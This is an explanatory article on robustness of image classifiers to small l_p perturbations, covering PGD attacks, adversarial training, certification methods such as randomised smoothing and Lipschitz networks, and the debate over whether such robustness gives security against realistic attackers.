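# Robustness to small l_p perturbations: why it is not a security guarantee, and what it shows about learned models

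## What small-perturbation robustness means and how it came to be studied

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many parameters set by training on labelled examples. In 2013 researchers began to document that someone who knows such a network can make it misclassify a photograph by changing the photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference. A classifier is robust to small l_p perturbations at a given input if no change below a fixed size, measured by an l_p norm, alters the class it assigns. Researchers have studied this property both to defend against attackers and to find out what networks learn.

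### Norms, balls and budgets

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, which usually run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length that an attacker adds to the first. The l_p norm turns that list into a single size:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change makes up more of the sum. The limit, called the l_infinity norm, is the size of the largest change to any one value. Researchers also write l_0 for the number of values changed, although that count is not strictly a norm.

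The norm ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of it. Its radius, ε, is the perturbation budget. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the usual definition: a classifier F is ε-locally robust at x if

$$\forall x' : \ \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow \ F(x') = F(x)$$

The formula doesn't include the correct label. A classifier that gives every input the same answer satisfies it everywhere but is useless, so any sensible measure has to combine robustness with accuracy. The formula also applies to one input at a time. No classifier with more than one answer can satisfy it for every possible image, because the answer has to change somewhere between an image it labels a cat and an image it labels a dog. In practice, people ask for robustness on the inputs a classifier is likely to receive.

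Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on the norm. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values per image. A common l_infinity budget is 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If an attacker changes every value by that full amount, the l_2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white has almost the same l_2 length, since three values change from 0 to 1 and √3 is about 1.73. But the l_infinity size of that change is 1, about 32 times the budget. An l_2 ball of radius 1.74 therefore contains both changes, while the l_infinity ball contains only the first.

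Researchers have justified the choice of ε in different ways. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a classifier should not respond to differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image file discards them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, they allowed a much larger ε of 0.25 because people can still read the altered digits easily. Mangal and colleagues describe the original aim as keeping the change imperceptible. Goodfellow (2018) rejected that reading in a keynote lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, and said that ε should be as large as possible while the correct label stays the same, whether or not a person can see the change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes an upper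 limit on ε, since an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey that no classifier could label.

### How an attack searches the ball

A budget bears on security only as part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, inferred the threat model that well over fifty papers on defences shared, often without stating it. The attacker receives a random input from the data and may add a perturbation of norm at most ε. The attack succeeds if it makes the classifier commit a specific mistake (in a targeted attack) or any mistake (in an untargeted one). The defender chooses the classifier first, and it has to withstand any perturbation the attacker is then allowed to add. In the strictest version,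 the white-box setting, the attacker also knows every parameter of the model.

Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so an attack has to search, guided by the loss L(θ, x, y). The loss is high when a network with parameters θ gives the correct label y of an image x a low probability. An attack holds θ fixed and adjusts x to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts θ to lower it. The gradient of the loss with respect to x shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each value in the image would raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes this gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

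One step is crude, because the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide to the loss further off. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues that takes many smaller steps and clips the result to the same ε, with better results for the attacker. In its general form this is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

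Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. For the l_infinity norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original value. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8, in units of 1/255. Seven steps in one direction would move a value 14 units, so the projection is needed to keep it within 8.

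Such a search can stop at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points in the ball around each of a few images. The searches ended at many different places, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This remains a conjecture, and they granted that there might be isolated higher peaks that such attacks miss.

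### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Once an attack is cheap enough to run repeatedly, it can become part of training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep the average loss low under these perturbations. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of labelled images, runs PGD on each against the current network, updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels, and repeats with fresh perturbations. Danskin's theorem justifies the update when the loss is smooth and the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the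 case for the method rests on experiments in which the loss on perturbed images fell steadily.

The strength of the inner search matters a good deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step attack with a large budget, the networks became robust to the narrow range of perturbations that attack produces but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

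### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change in the norm ball. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the ball includes the unmodified input. Researchers usually cannot compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, so they find upper and lower bounds on it.

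Running an attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed on inputs that survived the first. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that one CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. A wide network of the kind they used reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy. By 2023, according to Mangal and colleagues, researchers had developed probably hundreds more methods for training robust models, and commonly tested them with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. A stronger standard attack brings the reported figure closer to the true one, but the reported figure is still an upper bound.

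The lower bound comes from certificates. A certifier is a procedure that tries to prove that the model's answer is constant throughout the ball around one input, by methods that range from exact analysis of the network to statistical sampling. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model is right and the proof succeeds. If the certifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a fragile input robust, true robust accuracy is at least this high. It may well be higher, because many certifiers fail on inputs where the model is in fact robust. Certificates from sampling hold only with high probability, and the bound then carries the same qualification. So the order, for one model on one test set, is

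$$\text{certified accuracy} \ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy} \ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack} \ \le\ \text{clean accuracy}$$

Published papers often call the third of these quantities "robust accuracy", which makes a model sound safer than anyone has shown it to be.

### From malware filters to image networks

Researchers studied attacks on learned classifiers before they used norm balls to define them. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points to earlier work on spam filtering, where senders had good reason to reword their messages until they passed the filter. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper on malware that was posted again in 2017, already contained the gradient search with projection. In it, Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files from counts of about a hundred keywords.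 They were motivated by security, and specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability before they designed the attack.

Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but removing them can corrupt the file, so Biggio and colleagues only let their search raise the keyword counts. They limited the total number of keywords added, an l_1 distance that represented the attacker's effort. With the classifiers set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, five to ten additions got nearly every malicious file past a linear classifier. Attackers without access to the classifier, who trained a copy of it on only 100 files, did almost as well. The neural networks in the same test are an early case of a weak search making a model look robust. They at first seemed much harder to evade, but only because their gradients were close to zero for most malicious files and the search stalled. Evasion succeeded far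 more often once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest l_2 change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried, usually too faint to see. On MNIST, a network was still right about half the time under random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, whereas adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

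The changes also carried over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images, made adversarial examples for the first and enlarged the perturbations somewhat. The second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size, so the effect was not a quirk of one training run. They end the paper by asking how a network that generalises so well to new images can fail on near copies of them. The paper also introduced the term "adversarial examples", which at first covered only such small perturbations. Goodfellow, who coined the term, now prefers a wider sense that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

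In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a way to measure the problem, as a model's error on inputs perturbed within an l_infinity budget (a norm ball), and an attack fast enough to use during training. On MNIST, their adversarial training cut the error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They wanted to explain adversarial examples, which they attributed to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, and to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. Goodfellow later described the norm ball as a toy game for basic research. Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that much of the work on small perturbations began "with no security motivation attached".

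By 2017 the motive had shifted to security. Mądry and colleagues adopted the l_infinity ball from earlier work and presented low loss within it as a "concrete security guarantee", citing self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection as reasons to want one. They concluded that secure neural networks were within reach. In the same introduction, they observed that the errors show models do not learn the underlying concepts robustly. This is a claim about learning, and it would hold even if there were no attackers.

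### Two questions

Whether small-perturbation robustness stops attackers is a separate question from whether it tells us something about models. The first depends on whether someone who wants to get past a classifier would start from a random input and stay inside the ball, and on what else that person could do. To study the second, researchers only need a ball in which the correct label does not change, so that a change of answer is plainly an error and they can ask what the network was responding to. Gilmer and colleagues asked authors either to study attackers with realistic freedom or to give some other reason, probably not security, for keeping to small perturbations. Mangal and colleagues defend l_p robustness both as a minimal requirement for safe use where security matters and as a property that may bring other benefits.

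## What a robustness certificate proves and what it leaves open

A certificate covers every attack within the norm ball around an input, including those nobody has thought of yet. It is therefore the strongest possible assurance about small perturbations, and the fairest test of how well l_p robustness protects against an attacker.

### Sound certifiers

Mangal and colleagues write a certifier as a function C that returns 1 to declare a classifier F robust at x for the budget ε, and 0 otherwise. Soundness is then the condition that, for every x,

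$$C^F_\epsilon(x) = 1 \ \Rightarrow\ F \text{ is } \epsilon\text{-locally robust at } x$$

A sound certifier can return 0 even when the ball contains no adversarial example. One that returns 0 for every input is sound, though useless. A complete certifier returns 0 only when it has found an adversarial example in the ball. An incomplete one may also return 0 because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse to find a proof.

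Nearly all practical certifiers are incomplete, because complete certification takes so much computation. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete for ordinary networks, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows explosively with network size. Mangal and colleagues report that the best tools for certifying a finished network could need five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of inputs, even for a small network.

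Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability do not imply each other. Training on heavily distorted images may produce a network that is hard to fool, but with no way to prove it. A linear classifier can be certified with a short formula that gives the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

### Randomised smoothing

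Randomised smoothing was the first certifier to work on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the largest radius it can prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The method takes any base classifier f and builds a second classifier, g, from it. To classify an image x, g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs f on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the class that f returns most often:

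$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \ P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let p_A be the probability that f returns the top class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every perturbation whose l_2 length is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

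The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. All we know about f is that it returned A on a share p_A of the old cloud. The least favourable f consistent with this has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all its B answers on the side the cloud is moving towards. For that f, the probability of A after the move is

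$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above one half as long as the length of δ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). That is the formula for R with p_B = 1 − p_A. Every other f with the same p_A does at least as well. And since the least favourable f is a possible classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of that length spread evenly alters each value by 0.64/√150,528, which is about 0.4 of one grey level out of 255. An 8-bit image file can't store so small a change. An attacker who has to save the picture as such a file could stay within about the same radius by changing about 26,700 of the values by one level each, or a single value by 163 levels. The noise that g adds has a typical length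 of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194, which is roughly 300 times the radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this large random change drowns out the small adversarial one.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to put a lower confidence bound on p_A, then took p_B to be one minus that bound. If the bound is one half or less, the certifier abstains. It has at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius within which g is not robust, so smoothing is sound only with high probability. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took them 110 seconds. More recent tests in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 copies and took about 14 seconds per image.

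Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same class, the confidence bound on p_A stays slightly below 1, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Increasing σ raises this limit but makes the noisy copies harder to classify.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies. With 100 of them, Cohen and colleagues got an answer in 0.15 seconds. But they warn that an attacker can pick a perturbation slightly shorter than R that makes the top two classes almost equally likely. The procedure then keeps abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer.

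### Interval bounds and Lipschitz networks

Other certifiers analyze the network itself and give deterministic proofs. Inside an l_infinity ball of radius ε, each input value lies within ε of its original. Interval bound propagation starts with these ranges and computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's output, one layer at a time. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no perturbation within the ball can change the prediction.

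Interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. If two units always output the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere from −1 to 1. Such overestimates accumulate over the layers. Developers compensate by training the network to keep its intervals narrow, or by replacing intervals with sloping linear bounds, which are tighter. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper critical of how researchers present certification, judge both techniques infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data, because time and memory grow with the model. The training can also harm the network. When Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with an earlier method based on linear bounds, using the same small architecture, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to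 the earlier method's training, which had typically driven many of the network's weights to zero.

Lipschitz methods rest on a single number. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Suppose the network's score for the winning class leads the next score by a margin m. For l_2 changes, the answer is constant within

$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

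The factor √2 appears because the winning class's score can fall while another class's score rises. One run of the network gives m, so once L is known, the certificate takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction.

Finding a useful L is the hard part. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers always gives a valid upper bound, but the errors multiply too. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 10% too high, the product is 6.7 times too high and the certified radius is 6.7 times too small. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is 1, typically using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. They then train for large margins, because a network with a known L and small margins gives correct but negligible radii.

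Lipschitz certificates require a network with a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits the networks they can be used with. Attention, the central operation of the transformers behind current language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing works with any network because its proof assumes nothing about f.

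### From single inputs to accuracy under attack

A certificate covers one input, but a developer wants to know how often a model will be right under attack. Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two. Let D be the distribution of natural inputs. An attacker is any rule, random or not, that picks a perturbation of norm at most ε for each input, and D′ is the distribution of the perturbed inputs. For every such attacker, the model's accuracy on D′ is at least its certified accuracy on D.

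They assume that natural inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that the true label is constant within ε of every natural input. The proof is then a chain of four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy on } D' &= \mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{F(x+\delta) = F^*(x+\delta)\}\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{F(x+\delta) = F^*(x)\}\big] \\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{F(x+\delta) = F^*(x)\}\Big] \\
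&\ge \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbf{1}\{F(x) = F^*(x) \text{ and } C^F_\epsilon(x)=1\}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first line defines accuracy on perturbed inputs. The second uses the assumption that a perturbation within the budget does not change the true label. The third replaces the attacker's choice with the worst possible one, which cannot raise the result. In the last line, if the model is right at x and a sound certifier returns 1, the model is right throughout the ball, so the minimum is 1. The last expression is the certified accuracy.

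Only the assumption that the correct label is constant within each ε-ball is needed, because it implies the other assumption. If two differently labelled inputs were less than 2ε apart, the point midway between them would need both labels. Mangal and colleagues call the assumptions mild and cite measurements by Yang and colleagues, who found that differently labelled images in standard datasets are well separated. The constant-label assumption is less mild when ε is large. If an attacker can change what a picture shows without leaving the ball, the assumption fails, and the certificate guarantees that the model's prediction will stay the same even though the correct label has changed.

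Nobody knows D, so researchers estimate certified accuracy on a test set, which adds statistical error. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how much a sample average is likely to differ from the true one. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images and reported 49% certified accuracy at an l_2 radius of 0.5. With 500 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 5.5 points at 95% confidence, so the true certified accuracy is at least roughly 43% at that confidence level.

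### Certified wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues state a theorem that seems to undercut all this. A certificate at x may be for the correct class or an incorrect one, so its existence "does not intrinsically provide any information" about whether someone has attacked x. They illustrate this with a version of the constant classifier mentioned earlier, which gives its one class with probability 0.75 everywhere. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify every image at a radius of about 0.34, including those the classifier gets wrong. Brau and colleagues agree that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, and say no current approach comes close to certifying correctness.

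Mangal and colleagues have a second theorem that appears to show the opposite. It concerns a system that runs the certifier on each input it receives and declines to answer when the certifier returns 0. They conclude that if such a system answers, the input "is not an adversarial example".

A toy case shows how both can hold. Suppose that inputs are points on a line, that the classifier answers "cat" below 0 and "dog" above it, and that the certifier works with a budget of 1. An attacker shifts a picture of a cat from −0.5 to 0.5. The classifier now answers "dog", but the certifier finds both answers within 1 of the input, so the system declines to answer. Mangal and colleagues prove this protection. If the attacker instead shifts a picture of a cat from −3 to 2, the classifier answers "dog" at every point between 1 and 3, so the certifier certifies the wrong answer. The proof is still sound,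 because the answer is constant within 1 of the shifted input, but the original picture lies outside that range.

The theorems differ in what they assume about the attacker. Mangal and colleagues assume that the original input is within ε of the one received. A certified answer then matches the classifier's answer on the original, which is what they mean by "not an adversarial example", though both answers may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker who stays within the certified radius, but point out that the certificate can't show whether the attacker has done so. An untouched picture of a dog at 2 and the shifted cat are the same input to the certifier, so no calculation on that input could tell them apart. Experimenters have produced certified wrong answers of this kind on real image classifiers.

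The two papers disagree about what certificates do for security in practice, not about the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues think that today's certificates may amount to "security theater", because people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but do not see this as a full answer. They support the charge by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data, where others have warned that formal guarantees can become advertising. They do not report a case in which a certificate misled anyone, so the charge is plausible but remains a prediction about how people will behave.

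They also argue that certificates can help an attacker. Someone who sees the radius for each input knows that no adversarial example lies within it and can search only outside it. They therefore advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### What lies outside the proof

Even if an attacker keeps to a budget, a certificate in one norm may cover few of the changes that a budget in another norm allows. Cullen and colleagues show how to convert certificates between norms. In d dimensions, an l_2 certificate of radius r covers l_infinity changes only up to r/√d, which is 0.4 of a grey level in the smoothing example above. An attacker with an l_infinity budget of 8/255 on the same photograph can make a change with an l_2 length of about 12, or 19 times the certified radius.

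The proof is also local, so a certificate for today's photograph implies nothing about tomorrow's. A high certified accuracy on a test set doesn't show which future inputs are safe. The system can establish that only by certifying each input as it arrives. Mangal and colleagues consider only the Lipschitz family of methods fast enough for this. They add that a failed check leaves no guarantee of any kind, and that an attacker can deliberately cause failures to make the system less useful.

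Certified accuracy is an average over inputs drawn from the data distribution D. If it is 60%, the theorem guarantees 60% accuracy against an attacker who receives random inputs and perturbs them. It doesn't cover an attacker who can choose the starting input, because the inputs are then no longer random draws from D. Such an attacker can pick an input from the other 40%, some of which the model gets wrong even without a perturbation.

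Finally, the proof covers the model as a mathematical function, not the whole system in which it is deployed. Mangal and colleagues write that whether a robust model makes the system around it safe is relatively unexplored. The best evidence they cite comes from formal analyses of camera-guided machines. In these analyses, a more accurate vision model allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole system, and models tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. This supports a benefit to safety, but not specifically to security against attackers. Cullen and colleagues list threats that these certificates do not address, such as hidden triggers planted during training and theft of the model. They also note that the code that computes a certificate can have flaws. In differential privacy, researchers found attacks that exploited rounding in programs whose mathematics was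 correct.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy has risen a good deal since 2019. Much of the gain in smoothing came from a method published by Carlini and colleagues in 2022. It uses a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise) to clean each noisy copy before an off-the-shelf classifier labels it. Because the smoothing proof assumes nothing about f, the cleaning step can be part of f and the guarantee still holds. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained Lipschitz networks of up to two billion parameters and found that accuracy kept improving with size, whereas earlier designs had stopped improving at much smaller sizes. The table gives results for l_2 balls. A radius of 0.14 is 36/255, a common choice for Lipschitz methods.

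| Images | l_2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Type of proof | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 67% | probabilistic | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 64.4% | 74.4% | probabilistic | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 57% | probabilistic | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52.4% | 74.4% | probabilistic | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
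| ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% | deterministic | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% | deterministic | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 57.0% | 86.6% | probabilistic | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% | deterministic | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% | deterministic | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |

The rows from Sun and colleagues show their runs of the 2022 method, which they used as a baseline. Their own method chooses a noise level for each image. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy is lower than that of the baseline with σ = 0.5 up to a radius of 1.5. At a radius of 2.0 it certifies 17.0%, while that baseline certifies nothing because its radius is capped. The best deterministic results are close to the probabilistic ones on CIFAR-10, but less than half as high on ImageNet at radius 1.0. The 22.4%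 reached there is still well above the 14.2% of the earlier Lipschitz network in the same comparison.

Other branches of security would not accept figures like these. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, the slides for a 2019 USENIX talk, compares the attack success rates that different fields tolerate and credits the comparison to David Evans. Cryptographers aim for a success rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ and call a scheme broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. Systems security researchers aim for 2⁻³² and call a defence broken at 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Machine learning researchers aim for 2⁻¹, or half of all attacks, and call a defence broken at 2⁰, when every attack succeeds.

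Certificates have moved machine learning only a little way along this scale. The 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 leaves up to 18.3% of inputs, or about 2⁻²·⁵, open to an attacker within the ball, and the 64.4% on ImageNet leaves up to 35.6%, or about 2⁻¹·⁵. Even the 0.1% chance that a smoothing certificate is false, about 2⁻¹⁰, is roughly a thousand times the rate at which systems researchers call a defence broken. These figures are not strictly comparable, since a cryptographer's figure is the chance that an attack succeeds against a random key, while certified accuracy is the share of inputs that have a proof. But the difference hardly favours machine learning, because an attacker who can try repeatedly can look for an input without a proof.

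## What real attackers are free to do

The guarantees described so far apply to an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked who such an attacker might be. They looked for real products and services that someone would want to attack, worked out what the attacker could do in each case, and compared this with the rules that most defence papers assume. They criticise defences that claim to improve security, but exempt some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, including a spam study that also used a norm but gave a realistic reason for it.

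### Five kinds of action

Attackers differ in whether they can choose their starting input and in what constraints the input they submit must meet. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five classes of action, which the table lists from most to least restricted.

| Class | Starting input | What the attacker must submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Something a person cannot tell from the original | A driver alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it |
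| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | Anything that clearly keeps the original content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Chosen | Anything that looks real to a person | Banned visitors try to get one of their number past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Chosen | Anything that carries a certain kind of content or payload | A spammer sends an advertisement past a mail filter |
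| Unconstrained input | Chosen | Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People see the input in several of these scenarios, but they rarely care how far it is from an original. Viewers of the pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed and will watch a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. An attacker needs an imperceptible change only if an observer would notice a visible one and act on it. Gilmer and colleagues report that they "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". They grant that subtlety often helps, because an attacker can more easily deny a subtle change or use it for longer before anyone notices. But if a subtle change fails, an attacker who doesn't need subtlety can make a visible one or start from another input.

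Other researchers had proposed the number plate as an example. The driver has a reason to keep the plate looking normal, since the police may stop the car for something else. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it in court, so Gilmer and colleagues expect a misreading to lead only to a human review. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph, or some fake mud, would also stop a human reviewer from reading the plate.

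Even when an attacker's image must be indistinguishable from the original, a norm ball poorly describes the allowed changes. Few people would notice a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, but at sharp edges the shift changes pixel values by far more than the usual l_infinity budget. Images at the same l_2 distance from an original can range from nearly identical to obviously damaged. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for changes.

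A few months later, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) offered ad blocking as a counter-example. Developers had begun to build ad blockers that use a neural network to recognise advertisements by their appearance on the page. An advertising network trying to evade one has a particular advertisement to show, so it can't keep trying new ones until one succeeds, and it wants the reader to notice nothing odd. It can also download the ad blocker and study it. Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven visual detectors they tested with imperceptible changes. Ad blocking fits the norm-ball threat model well, because the attacker has a fixed starting input and full knowledge of the model. But the change may not have to be invisible, since a faint pattern across an advertisement would probably make it a little less attractive without making it worthless.

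### Stop signs, malware and faces

Gilmer and colleagues took each example that defence papers use as motivation and asked whether a determined attacker would prefer a small perturbation to methods that need no machine learning. The most common example is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. A subtle alteration takes expertise, may not work on a particular car's network, and has to keep working as the light and viewing angle change. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes no expertise and works on every car. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about their paper, adds dangling a fake tree branch in front of the sign. The main advantage of a subtle change is that it would probably go unrepaired for longer.

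Self-driving cars already have to handle signs that have blown over, missing signs, and pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. A car that can't handle these safely is dangerous even if nobody attacks it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a sign classifier that resists imperceptible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. Real attackers may also have little to gain financially from harming self-driving cars, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) remark in a footnote to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

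Malware authors have money at stake, but they write the program themselves rather than starting from a random sample, and it only has to run and do what they want. They can rewrite the code in a vast number of ways without changing what it does, and the more sophisticated ones already produce viruses that encrypt their payload and randomise the routine that decrypts it. Gilmer and colleagues discuss two defence papers that allowed the attacker to change only a few of the features a detector measures, which is an l_0 budget. A malware author has no reason to keep that number small unless changing more features is difficult.

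The attacker's cost is a better reason for a limit, as it was in the PDF experiments of 2013. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) defines several properties based on what it costs an attacker to change each feature. Under one property, the cheap features are divided into groups, and an attacker must change at least one feature in every group to evade a high-confidence detection. Another requires stability under small changes, with a separate scale for each feature because the same numerical change may be trivial in one and enormous in another. These properties must hold for every possible input, whereas a certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one input.

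Face recognition is a less clear-cut case. Sharif and colleagues had shown that glasses with specially patterned frames could make a system mistake the wearer for someone else. At a checkpoint with a human guard, Gilmer and colleagues would expect an attacker to prefer a good prosthetic disguise, because the guard may compare the visitor with the picture that the system returns. The banned visitors in the table have even more freedom, because any one of them can try to get in, wearing any disguise that passes for an ordinary face, and the guards have never seen their real faces.

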